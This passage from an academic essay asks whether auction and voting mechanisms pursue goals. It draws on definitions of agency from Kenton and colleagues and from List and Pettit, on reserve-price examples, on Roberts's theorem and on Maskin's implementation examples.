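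On this view, a look-up table does not pursue a goal. That rules out Maskin's energy mechanism, which is a table with four cells, and the table of 10¹⁸ entries that could replace a solver. The objection does not apply to the solver itself, because it computes each allocation when the bids arrive. The solver must still meet the main requirement, that something in the system acts when the goal is not met.

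### Adapting to a different world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object to an earlier definition that considers only what a system actually does, because that definition could count the rock as an agent.

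Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has many trials in which to find this out. The two figures change places, and the mouse switches to left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice usually carried it the wrong way.

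Kenton and colleagues record these responses in a *mechanised causal graph*. The ordinary causal graph for this example is

choice → position → cheese,

where each arrow shows a direct influence. The mechanised graph adds another node for each variable, representing how that variable depends on its causes. For position, the extra node is the slipperiness of the ice. For getting the cheese, it is where the experimenter tends to put it, and for the choice, it is the mouse's decision rule. If a change in one of these mechanisms leads to a change in another, the graph has an arrow between them. In this case, arrows run to the decision rule from both of the others. They point backwards compared with the ordinary graph, because the mouse chooses as it does on account of what its choice will lead to.

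The experimenter can cut some of the links to separate what the mouse wants from what it only uses. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so it cares about position only as a means. But it responds to the location of the cheese even though nothing else depends on the cheese, and it would stop responding only if its choice had no effect at all. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it runs from something the agent wants for its own sake to a decision.

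Kenton and colleagues then consider a thermostat whose heater has been changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so they don't count it as an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, when an AI system learns by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished system if it no longer learns.

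Pettit also excludes the thermostat, for a different reason. It acts when the room is too cold, which is a rudimentary form of correction, but it has one sensor and one switch with a fixed connection between them. If someone opens a window and the heater can't keep up, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room. Pettit (2023) later lists *purposive flexibility* as the first element of group agency, and a thermostat has hardly any.

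### A porter who delivers to the loser

An auction can be reversed in the same way as the heater. Suppose two bidders, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, take part in a second-price auction for a painting, without a reserve. The clerk writes down the higher bidder's name and a price equal to the lower bid. But the porter always takes the painting and the bill to the lower bidder, who therefore pays her own bid.

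If both bidders know about the porter, each will bid 0. A bidder who bids 0 gets the painting for nothing if her rival bids more. If her rival also bids 0, she has an even chance of getting it for nothing, and any higher bid would leave her with no chance. The painting therefore goes to one of them at random, and the winner's expected value falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The rule itself does not adapt. The clerk still writes down the name of the higher bidder, or tosses a coin if the bids are equal, just as the thermostat still switches on the reversed heater. The rule alone is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. It doesn't meet List and Pettit's requirement either, because it triggers no action when the painting goes to the wrong person.

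The bidders do adapt, so the rule and the bidders together are a better candidate for pursuit. If the bidders had kept bidding their values, the painting would always have gone to the person who valued it less, and the winner's expected value would have been only 1/3. By changing their bids, they recover half of the expected value that the porter's mistake would otherwise have lost.

But they would also change their bids if that made the allocation worse. Suppose that the porter delivers correctly but nobody ever collects the money, and the highest bid allowed is 1. Honest bids would still send the painting to the right person. With nothing to pay, however, each bidder does best by bidding 1, and the winner is again random:

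| | Winner's expected value, honest bids | Winner's expected value, adapted bids | Bidders' joint gain, honest bids | Bidders' joint gain, adapted bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter delivers to the lower bidder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Nobody collects the money | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

When nobody collects the money, adaptation reduces both efficiency and the bidders' joint gain. In both cases, each bidder adapts to get as much as she can for herself, given what the other does. In a mechanised causal graph, the terminal arrows would therefore start at the two bidders' separate gains, not at total value. If one bidder in the ordinary auction came to value the painting twice as much, the efficient allocation might change, but the other bidder would have no reason to change her bid.

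An auction house that wanted efficiency would replace the porter. If it couldn't, it could tell the clerk to write down the lower bidder's name. The porter would then deliver the painting to the higher bidder with a bill for the lower bid, so honest bidding would again be a dominant strategy and the expected value would return to 2/3. The rule and such a designer together pass both tests.

This result agrees with the designer view about where the goal comes from, but somebody's past purpose is not enough. A dead designer can't correct anything, so on List and Pettit's account an old voting procedure belongs to a system with a goal only if somebody alive would change it when it failed. Kenton and colleagues' definition is more lenient if we include the creation process, because it is enough that the framers would have written a different procedure had they known the world was different.

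### A reserve price after values fall

The porter changes what happens after the clerk has applied the formula, but the world can also change before the bids arrive. Suppose a seller who wants revenue has set a reserve of 1/2, which is optimal for two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1. The bidders' tastes then change, and their values become uniform between 0 and 1/2. Nobody is willing to pay the reserve, so revenue is zero. With a reserve of 1/4, she would have earned 5/24 on average, half the 5/12 she averaged before the change. Even with no reserve, she would have averaged 1/6.

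This time the bidders don't adapt in any useful way. To buy the item, a bidder would have to pay at least 1/2 for something worth less than that to her. Her only other options are to stay away or submit a bid that fails, so years could pass without a sale.

Under the old distribution, an item goes unsold a quarter of the time, so the chance of five unsold items in a row is about one in a thousand. A seller who noticed such a run would have good reason to revise her estimate of the bidders' values and lower the reserve. She has what List and Pettit require: a representation of what bidders will pay, a motivation to earn revenue, and the ability to act when revenue falls short.

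VCG handles the same fall in values without intervention, because honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. The item goes to the bidder with the higher value, and the winner's expected value is 1/3, the highest possible. VCG therefore does well on contextual resilience, at least for changes in what people want.

However, VCG achieves this without correcting anything. Scales can weigh sugar after gold without being adjusted, but we wouldn't say they adapted to the sugar. To test whether a system adapts, we need a change that makes its present way of working fail. In the earlier sale of two items, bidder 1 valued the pair at 10, bidder 2 valued item A at 6, and bidder 3 valued item B at 7. Suppose A is a licence to run a bar, and bidder 2 would run it so noisily that a neighbour would lose 5. Selling the items separately is now worth 13 − 5 = 8, so the efficient allocation gives both to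 bidder 1, but VCG still sells them to bidders 2 and 3.

If the neighbour could report her loss along with the bidders' values, VCG would choose the efficient allocation again. But somebody has to notice the problem and invite her to take part.

### Markets that push back

Traders in a wider market have many more ways to respond to a faulty rule than two bidders who can only submit bids. The blog post *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?* collects cases in which markets seem to resist control. When a government caps a price, queues and side payments appear. When it bans a trade, the trade continues through intermediaries, and when a currency collapses, people use foreign money or barter. The post suggests testing for agency by whether a system persists, adapts, responds to different interventions in different and structured ways, and recovers after a disruption, but it leaves open whether markets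 are agents.

Rules and traders together may also fit a definition by Alex Flint that Kenton and colleagues discuss. Flint calls part of the world an *optimising system* if it moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. The definition doesn't require anyone in the system to want the target. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment.

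Pettit does not count markets as group agents, and remarks that the bond market is just a network of traders. In a review of List and Pettit's *Group Agency*, Champagne (2014) objects that this kind of exclusion is hard to justify. List and Pettit begin with ordinary talk about groups, including talk of what the financial markets expect, and they draw on Dennett's intentional stance. Champagne argues that if what matters is whether we can predict a group by treating it as an agent, highly organised groups have no special claim to agency. He also notes that List and Pettit allow people to contribute to a group agent without knowing that it exists. The traders' ignorance of any common goal is therefore not enough to disqualify the market.

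A better approach is to check what the market recovers after a disruption. Suppose two fans would pay 90 and 70 for the last ticket to a concert. In an ascending auction, the first fan buys it for about 70, and the total gain is 90. If the law caps the price at 20 and the ticket goes to whoever queues first, the second fan would be willing to spend up to 50 worth of time in the queue, so the first fan has to come early enough that she gives up about 50 worth of time. The ticket is still sold, and still to the fan who values it more, but the time spent queuing reduces the total gain to about 40, of which she and the seller each get about 20.

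Resale provides stronger evidence for the opposing side. When the porter's mistake leaves the painting with a random bidder, the other bidder can try to buy it from her. If they use the double auction and play its best equilibrium, in which they trade when the gain is at least a quarter, resale adds 9/64 to the expected value of 1/2. The total, about 0.64, is close to the efficient allocation's 0.67, even though nobody has repaired the original auction.

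The remaining loss comes from trades that would benefit both sides slightly but don't happen, because each side names a price meant to get a better deal. Researchers in AI alignment have debated whether such missed gains show that a market is not an agent. Those who think so point out that nobody can drain a market of resources through a clever series of trades. But an agent with a single utility function would also never refuse a certain gain, and a market can. Suppose an outsider offers two deals to a market with two traders. One deal takes an apple from Ann and gives Ben two pears, and the other gives Ann three apples and takes two pears from Ben. Ann refuses the first deal and Ben refuses the second, although together they would leave Ann two apples richer and Ben no worse off.

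The reply is that sufficiently clever traders would find a way to take such gains. Ann and Ben could accept both deals and share the two extra apples. A group that did this consistently would behave like one agent with preferences about who gets what, although its members would also need some idea of a fair division. By the end of the debate, the sceptical side largely accepted this reply for highly intelligent traders, and the other side accepted that many existing systems miss such gains.

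The two bidders in the porter example could take this advice. Before the painting arrives, they might agree that each will name a sum, and that whoever names the larger sum will keep the painting and pay the other bidder half of that sum. In equilibrium, each names two thirds of her value. If their values are 0.9 and 0.6, they name 0.6 and 0.4, so the first keeps the painting and pays the second 0.3. The painting always ends up with the bidder who values it more, so the expected value is back to 2/3. Whatever her value, each bidder expects to gain more than she would from the coin toss alone.

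The bidders and the faulty rule have restored efficiency without the auction house, but the bidders did it by designing another mechanism. They would have reason to make the same agreement even if the porter were reliable. In the ordinary auction, their joint gain is 1/3 on average, and the seller gets another 1/3. If both bid 0 and settle the matter between themselves, they share the full 2/3. The ordinary auction was already efficient, so efficiency can't be the purpose of that agreement. If the agreement has created an agent, it consists of the two bidders and pursues their joint profit at the seller's expense.

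### Mechanisms inside group agents

List and Pettit's best cases of group agency are organisations with procedures for forming a common view. Mechanism design matters to them too, as a way to make these procedures work. Moen illustrates the problem with a committee of three that has to decide whether to give a young academic tenure. The candidate must meet two standards, and a member supports tenure only if he or she thinks that both are met:

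| | First standard met? | Second standard met? | Give tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

The majority view is inconsistent, even though each member's view is consistent. One solution is the *premise-based procedure*, in which the committee votes on the two standards and accepts whatever follows. Under this procedure, the committee gives the candidate tenure, although two of its three members oppose this. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group can have attitudes that don't reduce to those of its members.

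This result depends on honest votes. If B cares mainly about the final decision, he can vote "no" on the first standard, and C can vote "no" on the second. Both standards then fail, and the committee rejects the candidate. Moen compares three procedures and finds that all three give the same outcome when members vote strategically. The committee refuses tenure if the members care most about the decision and grants it if they care most about the standards.

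List and Pettit make incentive compatibility one of three requirements for a group agent that functions well, along with acquiring true information and respecting its members' rights. They call the members the group's eyes and ears. A company that gets false reports from its managers is poorly informed, and a good mechanism can help it get honest ones. Implementation can therefore help a group agent pursue a goal it already has.

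Honest reports don't create a group agent, though. The bidders at the painting sale report their values honestly, but they form no opinion and take no action as a group. The committee is an agent, but that doesn't make its voting procedure one.

Moen doubts that organisations can meet the requirement. A theorem by Franz Dietrich and List implies that, for logically connected questions like those in the tenure case, every acceptable non-dictatorial procedure sometimes allows a member to change the result by voting dishonestly. List and Pettit suggest choosing a procedure that suits what the members care about, or encouraging the members to care about honesty. Moen replies that under the first remedy, the members' preferences would still determine the decision. The second could work if members approved of honest votes and disapproved of dishonest ones, but a majority who vote strategically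 are unlikely to disapprove of dishonest votes. He concludes that we should explain what groups do only in terms of individual agents.

The dispute bears on who holds the goal when the designer is a government or a company. Pettit counts the bodies that govern societies as group agents, so on his account a government can want an efficient auction in its own right. If Moen is right, only individual officials can want it, as Buchanan thought. The goal doesn't belong to the auction rule on either account.

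### Where to draw the boundary

All these verdicts depend on what we count as part of the system. The thermostat is an agent only when combined with the process that created it, and the auction rule only when combined with its designer. One might object that the test's result therefore depends more on where we draw the boundary than on the auction.

Kenton and colleagues accept much of this. What counts as a decision in their graphs depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a real decision but includes the variables it directly affects, their method labels those variables as decisions. Suppose that a seller lowers her reserve whenever bidders' values fall. If a model includes the values, the reserve and the revenue but not the seller, the method will label the reserve as a decision that aims at revenue, and the auction will look like an agent.

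The number of agents identified in a system can also depend on the model's level of detail. Kenton and colleagues describe two models of an actor-critic system and regard both as accurate. The more detailed model shows the actor and the critic as two agents with different objectives, while the coarser model shows a single agent.

This is less damaging than it may seem, because verdicts about different systems don't contradict each other. For example, a car with a driver can steer even though its engine alone can't. Once we specify the system, an experiment could show whether it would adapt. The definition of a mechanism already sets a boundary that excludes the participants' preferences and the designer, and nothing inside it adapts to the porter or to the fall in values.

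A defender of the rule could object that the porter changed the mechanism itself, since an outcome function assigns paintings to people and not just names to a clerk's list. If so, the rule did not fail to adapt, because it was replaced by another rule. This objection doesn't apply to the example of the noisy bar, where the items go exactly where the outcome function assigns them and the change is in the allocation's effect on the neighbour.

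Rules that update themselves are harder to classify. Suppose a seller holds many auctions a month and uses software that sets each month's reserve at half the highest bid of the month before. When values fall from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 1/2, the seller earns nothing for a month. The software then lowers the reserve to about 1/4, and average revenue rises to about 5/24, provided bidders don't understate their values to get a lower reserve later. If we treat each month's auctions as a separate mechanism, the software replaces one rule with another, as a designer would. But we could also treat the whole year as one mechanism, whose outcome function is a fixed mapping from all the year's bids to all its sales.

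Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to be clear about whether a variable is an ordinary event or part of the machinery that produces events. The reserve is machinery in the monthly model and an ordinary event in the yearly one. Under either description, the software responds to only one kind of change. If the buyers stopped paying their bills, it would keep setting reserves from their bids, because it has no record of payments. A mouse also adapts only to changes it can detect and learn from, so the mouse and the software may differ only in degree. An auction with a permanent reserve of 1/2 lacks even the software's limited ability to adapt.

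## Whether a fixed rule settles which objective it serves

An auction with a permanent reserve of 1/2 always responds to the same bids in the same way. The highest bidder gets the painting if she bids more than 1/2, and she pays the second-highest bid or 1/2, whichever is higher. Suppose somebody finds this rule in an old file, with no record of who wrote it. On the designer view, we would have to find the author to learn what the rule is for, while on the behavioural view the rule and its results should be enough. But at least three people with different aims or beliefs could have written this rule.

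### Three designers with the same reserve

Una is a dealer who has no use for the painting and wants revenue. She believes each bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1. A bidder with value v then has a virtual value of 2v − 1, which is zero at v = 1/2, so she sets the reserve price at 1/2.

Esther is also a dealer who wants revenue, but she believes that values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/2, so low values are common. The chance that a value exceeds v is e^(−2v), and the density is 2e^(−2v). The virtual value is v minus the ratio of that chance to the density. The ratio is 1/2 for every v, so the virtual value is v − 1/2, which is again zero at 1/2. Myerson's proof assumed a highest possible value, which this distribution lacks, but the University of Edinburgh lecture includes the exponential among the distributions for which this kind of auction is optimal. With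 two bidders, the reserve raises Esther's expected revenue from 0.25 to about 0.33. By a formula in *Heavy Tails Make Happy Buyers* (2020), it lowers the bidders' expected joint gain from 0.50 to about 0.30.

Clara is a collector who owns the painting and values it at 1/2. She wants it to go to whoever values it most, herself included, so she should sell only to a bidder who values it at more than 1/2. Her auction is VCG with the owner as an extra participant. If the painting sells, the winner pays the second bid or 1/2, whichever is higher, because either the runner-up or Clara would otherwise have had it. If there are two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, the reserve price of 1/2 raises the expected total value from 2/3 to 17/24, counting 1/2 whenever Clara keeps the painting.

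Many other beliefs would lead a dealer to the same reserve. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the virtual value for the generalised Pareto distributions, a family that includes the uniform and the exponential. By this formula, the optimal reserve equals the average value when the lowest possible value is zero. A dealer who expects an average of 1/2 will therefore choose a reserve of 1/2, whichever of these distributions she assumes.

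The overlap can also occur without a reserve. *Heavy Tails Make Happy Buyers* reports that adding a reserve price to a second-price auction does not increase revenue when values follow a Pareto Type I distribution, which is heavy-tailed. A dealer who expected such values would adopt the rule that Vickrey proposed for efficiency.

Knowing what the painting is worth to its owner would help. Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, prove that the most profitable reserve is always above the seller's own value. If Una valued the painting at 1/2, for example, her most profitable reserve would be 3/4. A reserve equal to her value is therefore a sign that she wants efficiency. But her value can't be determined from the rule, which contains only the number 1/2.

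### How each designer would revise the rule

The three designers would respond differently if their circumstances changed:

| Change | Una's reserve | Esther's reserve | Clara's reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Every bidder's value doubles | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Keeping the painting is worth 1/4 more to the owner | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If values became uniform between 0 and 2, Una would raise the reserve to 1, but Clara would leave it at 1/2. With a reserve of 1, Clara would refuse a bidder who valued the painting at 0.8, although it is worth only 0.5 to her. The last row separates Una from Esther, who has the same objective but different beliefs. It doesn't separate Esther from Clara, so we need both changes to tell all three designers apart.

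The rule includes none of these revisions, but another rule could include some of them. For example, *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) models a seller who computes the most profitable reserve from the distribution of the bids she observes. If bidders reported honestly and their values doubled, this procedure would raise the reserve from 1/2 to 1, as Una would. We might conclude that a seller who follows it wants revenue.

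But an owner who wants efficiency could also want this procedure. Suppose she would give an unsold painting to a friend whose value comes from the same distribution as the bidders'. If she keeps the painting from the bidders, it is then worth the average value, which is 1/2 when values are uniform between 0 and 1, and 1 when they are uniform between 0 and 2. She would make the same revision as Una for a different reason. A different kind of change would distinguish them. If values became uniform between 1/2 and 3/2, the average would be 1, but the most profitable reserve would be 3/4.

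Revisions therefore reveal more about an objective than a fixed rule does, though how much depends on which changes we try. Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on when experiments can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to design new situations, and the agent must choose optimally in all of them. An experimenter could question Una and Clara about hypothetical markets. The written rule has the same reserve in every market, so the experiment works only with the people who might revise it.

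### Different rules for the same objective

One objective can also lead to several rules. By the revenue equivalence theorem, Una could earn the same average revenue if winners paid their own bids, as long as she kept the reserve price. Riley and Samuelson describe two auctions with more unusual rules that also earn 5/12 on average when there are two bidders with uniformly distributed values.

In the "Sad Loser" auction, each bidder pays an entry fee of 1/4. The higher bidder gets the item and keeps the money she bid, while the lower bidder forfeits hers. In the "Santa Claus" auction, the higher bidder pays her own bid, but the seller gives everyone who bids b > 1/2 a present of b²/2 − 1/8. A bidder with a value of 0.9 would face these payments in equilibrium:

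| Auction | Her bid | Payment if she wins | Payment if she loses | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, reserve 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.53 |
| First-price, reserve 1/2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Sad Loser | 2.80 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 0.53 |
| Santa Claus | 0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

In the second-price auction, her rival's value is below 0.5 half the time, and she then pays 0.5, which contributes 0.25 to her average payment. Four times in ten it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and she then pays 0.7 on average, which contributes 0.28, for a total of 0.53. In the first-price auction she pays her bid only when she wins, which happens 90% of the time, so to pay the same average she must bid 0.53/0.9, or about 0.59. For any value v of at least 0.5, the first-price bid is v/2 + 1/(8v).

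The four averages are equal because all four auctions give the painting to the bidder with the higher value if that value is above 1/2, and to nobody otherwise. An auction that allocates the painting differently can earn less. In Riley and Samuelson's example, a "matching auction", one bidder names a price of at least 1/2 and the other can take the painting by matching it. The second bidder sometimes gets the painting even though she values it less, and average revenue falls to 3/8.

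Una has no reason to prefer any of the four auctions as long as the bidders care only about their average gain. But if they dislike risk, they will bid more in a first-price auction, because a higher bid reduces the risk of losing. Their bids in a second-price auction stay the same, so Una would then prefer the first-price format. Clara wouldn't need to switch, since the painting goes to the same person under both.

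### Roberts's theorem

A theorem that the economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 supports the behavioural view. It shows that in a broad class of settings, a mechanism that makes honesty worthwhile must behave as if it maximised something.

The theorem requires a finite set of at least three outcomes. Participants can make or receive payments, and each cares about her value for the outcome less what she pays. Her values are *unrestricted*, which means that she may attach any number at all to each outcome. A function f selects one outcome for each list of values, and it is *onto*, meaning that every outcome is selected for some list. Finally, f must be implementable in dominant strategies, which here requires only a payment rule that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. Under these conditions there are weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative and not all zero, and a constant c(a) for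 each outcome, such that f always selects an outcome that maximises

λ₁v₁(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) + c(a).

Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, describe such functions as weighted VCG. Suppose a city can build an opera house, a school or a park. One resident values them at 6, 3 and 0, and another at 0, 4 and 5. With equal weights and no constants, the totals are 6, 7 and 5, so the city builds the school. If the first resident's weight is 2, the totals become 12, 10 and 5, and the city builds the opera house. Adding a constant of −3 to the opera house's total lowers it to 9, so the city builds the school again.

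The proof starts with one participant and holds the others' reports fixed. Her payment can then depend only on the outcome, so she faces a price for each outcome. If a change in her values moves the outcome from a to b, her value for b cannot have fallen relative to her value for a, since otherwise she would still prefer a at those prices. Applying this to each participant in turn gives Roberts's key condition: if f selects a, and everyone's value for a then rises by more than their value for any other outcome, f still selects a.

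Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, continue from there for functions that treat all outcomes alike. (This is Arunava Sen, not Amartya Sen.) They represent each outcome by the list of values it gives the participants, such as (6, 0) for the opera house. Roberts's condition implies that the choice between two lists doesn't depend on what else is available, so f ranks the lists. With at least three outcomes, any three lists can appear together in one state, which rules out cycles. The ranking has three further properties:

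- A list that is better for everyone ranks higher.
- Adding the same amounts to two lists doesn't change their order.
- There are no sudden jumps.

The weights then come from geometry. Let x and y be lists that rank at least as high as some list z, and let m be the midpoint of x and y. If m ranked below z, both x and y would rank above m. Adding equal amounts to two lists leaves their order unchanged, and adding half of y − x to both x and m turns x into m and m into y. So m would also rank above y, which contradicts y ranking above m. The lists that rank at least as high as z therefore form a region with no dents. For two participants, we can draw a straight line through z with the whole region on one side, and its slope gives the ratio of the weights. The slope is the same at every z, again because adding equal amounts to two lists preserves their order. If f favours some outcomes regardless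 of values, the constants account for that.

Marchant and Mishra point out in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives* that the theorem fails for two outcomes. For example, suppose three residents decide whether to build a bridge, and the city builds it if at least two of them report valuing it at more than 10. Each resident whose report is needed to get it built pays 10. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but no weighted sum describes the decision. If the first two residents value the bridge at 11, the city builds it however much the third dislikes it, so the third resident's weight must be zero. By symmetry, all the weights must be zero.

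Auctions also fall outside the theorem, because a bidder who cares only about what she gets attaches a value of zero to every outcome in which she gets nothing, so her values are restricted. Mishra and Sen note that auctions allow other implementable functions. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to some participants whose satisfaction isn't linear in money. It obtains a similar sum of the amounts they are willing to pay, provided that nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy.

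The auction with a reserve of 1/2 has Roberts's form anyway. It selects the largest of the bids and 1/2, so each bidder has a weight of one and the outcome "no sale" has a constant of 1/2. The weighted sum of the bidders' values plus this constant is Clara's objective. Una's auction maximises it in every state, even though Una doesn't care about it and may never have thought of it.

Roberts's theorem explains why so many truthful mechanisms look like maximisers, but it also makes the resemblance weaker evidence that anyone aims at the sum. The MEG score compares how well a goal predicts a mechanism's choices with how well a random guess does. If the mechanism meets Roberts's conditions, some weighted sum will predict its choices even if its author only wanted honest reports. That sum might not even be a plausible goal for a community, since it could give one participant a weight of one and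 everyone else zero, making her a dictator.

The particular weights and constants are more informative, but they too can have several explanations. Mishra and Sen show that a truthful rule that treats all outcomes and all participants alike must be efficient. A council that wants only to be impartial and to get honest answers will therefore end up with a rule that maximises total value, and an observer could easily mistake efficiency for the council's aim.

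### Measuring a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is granularity, meaning that it is hard to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. A mouse running towards cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. Similarly, Una's goal could be revenue in general or only revenue from this year's sales.

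Rajcic and Søgaard's other main reason is the problem of the two mice, whose choices make sense only if we model how each responds to the other. They conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the model used to study it, not an underlying property of the system.

One reply is that researchers can state a measure's candidate goal openly. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG relative to a specified utility function, a class of such functions or a set of variables. Once a researcher has specified one of these and described the situation, anyone else can calculate the same score. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls such choices a "reference frame". A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept part of this reply, since they don't object to the scores as practical tools, provided that researchers make the modelling assumptions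 prominent.

However, stating the candidates doesn't help us choose between Una, Esther and Clara. For Clara, selling to a bidder who bids b is worth b, and keeping the painting is worth 1/2. For the two dealers, we can use the virtual values that their auctions maximise in each state:

| Designer | Selling at a bid of b | Keeping the painting |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | b | 1/2 |
| Esther | b − 1/2 | 0 |
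| Una | 2b − 1 | 0 |

Subtracting 1/2 from both of Clara's numbers gives Esther's, and doubling Esther's gives Una's. The three are the same utility function on different scales, so their MEG scores must be equal.

Anyone who repeats the calculation will find the same tie, so the tie doesn't make the score subjective. But it supports Rajcic and Søgaard's narrower point that behaviour may not single out one goal. More data wouldn't help here, because we could observe every possible pair of bids and still not know which of the three women wrote the rule.

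### Looking inside the program

A defender of the rule might suggest looking at how a computer carries it out. Una's program could store her distribution of values, search for the most profitable reserve before each sale and then apply it to the bids. Clara's could store the painting's value to her and treat it as an extra bid. A third could contain only a table of the winner and price for each pair of bids. If bids are whole numbers of cents from 0 to 200, the table has 201 × 201 = 40,401 entries. At present, the three programs produce the same results.

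The programs respond differently to edits. If we replace Una's stored distribution with one that is uniform between 0 and 2, her program sets the reserve at 1. Clara's program has no distribution to replace, but if we change her stored value to 3/4, it sets the reserve at 3/4. Changing an entry in the table affects only sales with that pair of bids. We can therefore see how each program would revise the reserve without waiting for the market to change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this kind of inspection could identify a neural network's goals more reliably than its behaviour does, though they consider the methods immature.

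Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, though they concede that the classifier itself may have been inadequate. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, and Arghal and colleagues had more success with a language model's internal activity during a task. Auction software is easier still to interpret, since its programmers can say what each stored number represents.

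Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a goal need not lie entirely inside a system. A mouse may learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing in its head that represents cheese itself. Una's stored distribution is similarly just a list of numbers. It describes the bidders only because she estimated it from evidence about them, and its connection with revenue depends on the program using it to set the prices they pay.

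Even if the three programs differ in their goals, the auction rule doesn't, because they all currently run the same mechanism. If Una's program has a goal that the table lacks, as Pettit's exclusion of look-up tables would suggest, that goal belongs to the program rather than to the rule. Extending the table would also make the contrast harder to detect. A longer table could list the right results for many distributions and match Una's program on all of them. The two would differ only on an unlisted distribution, for which Una's program would calculate a new reserve and the table would have no entry.

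## What changes when a planner who wants the goal takes the place of the rule

Una, Esther and Clara would all sell the painting on the same terms because all three apply the same rule. Suppose one of them dropped the rule, read the bids and then did whatever best served her aim. Her decisions could change, and so could the bids once the bidders knew. Economists have studied such replacements for decades because they were interested in trust and enforcement. They weren't asking whether rules have goals, but their results come close to testing this. If applying a rule amounted to pursuing its goal, a person who pursued that goal could replace the rule and nothing would change.

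### Why the energy table contains coal

Maskin's energy table has four fuels, but the authority's function only prescribes oil or gas. If the authority removed the other two, no game could yield only oil in one state and only gas in the other. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so the same pairs of messages would be equilibria in both states. Coin tosses wouldn't help, because Alice would still want the highest chance of gas and Bob the lowest, whatever the state.

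The authority therefore needs at least one fuel that it never prescribes, though one is enough. This table has coal in both of the cells that the authority hopes to avoid:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | coal | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and coal to gas, so Left is dominant for him, and Alice then plays Top because she prefers oil to coal. In state 2, Alice prefers coal to oil and gas to coal, so Bottom is dominant for her, and Bob then plays Right. The outcome is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, as the function prescribes.

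Coal separates the states because Alice and Bob each rank it differently in state 1 than in state 2. Alice, for example, puts it below oil in state 1 and above oil in state 2. Nobody ever burns coal, but the table works only because the authority would deliver it, even though its own goal rules coal out, if Alice and Bob chose a cell that assigns it.

### Two officials

Maskin's lecture includes nobody who could refuse to order the coal, so suppose an official takes the place of the table and the two states are equally likely. She hears Alice's and Bob's messages, infers what she can about the state, and orders whichever fuel she then thinks best. She scores 10 if both consumers get their first or second choice, and 0 otherwise.

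This official will never order coal. If she thinks state 1 is more likely she orders oil, if she thinks state 2 is more likely she orders gas, and if she can't tell she is willing to order either. Alice and Bob know this, so they are back in a game with two fuels, in which Alice always pushes for gas and Bob for oil. In a game of pure opposition, every equilibrium gives the same chance of each result. The chance of gas, g, is therefore the same in both states, and the official orders the right fuel with probability

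½(1 − g) + ½g = ½.

She does no better than the coin toss that Maskin dismissed as too naive, while the table is right every time.

A second official differs from the first only in giving coal a score of 7, because it is nobody's last choice. She still gives 10 to a fuel that both consumers rank first or second. If she knew the state, she would order oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, so she has the same social choice function as the first official. But if Alice and Bob contradict each other and leave her thinking the states are equally likely, oil and gas each average a score of 5 and coal scores 7, so she wants to order coal. She can follow the table above without a rule to bind her, and honest reports are an equilibrium.

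The two officials share the same social choice function, because it specifies only what they would choose if they knew the state. Whether either of them can replace the table depends on what they would choose when uncertain about the state.

### Where the rule succeeds and the planner fails, and the reverse

Baliga and colleagues developed a general theory of planners like these. Three or more participants know the state and send nonbinding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. The planner then updates her beliefs and chooses the outcome that maximizes her expected payoff.

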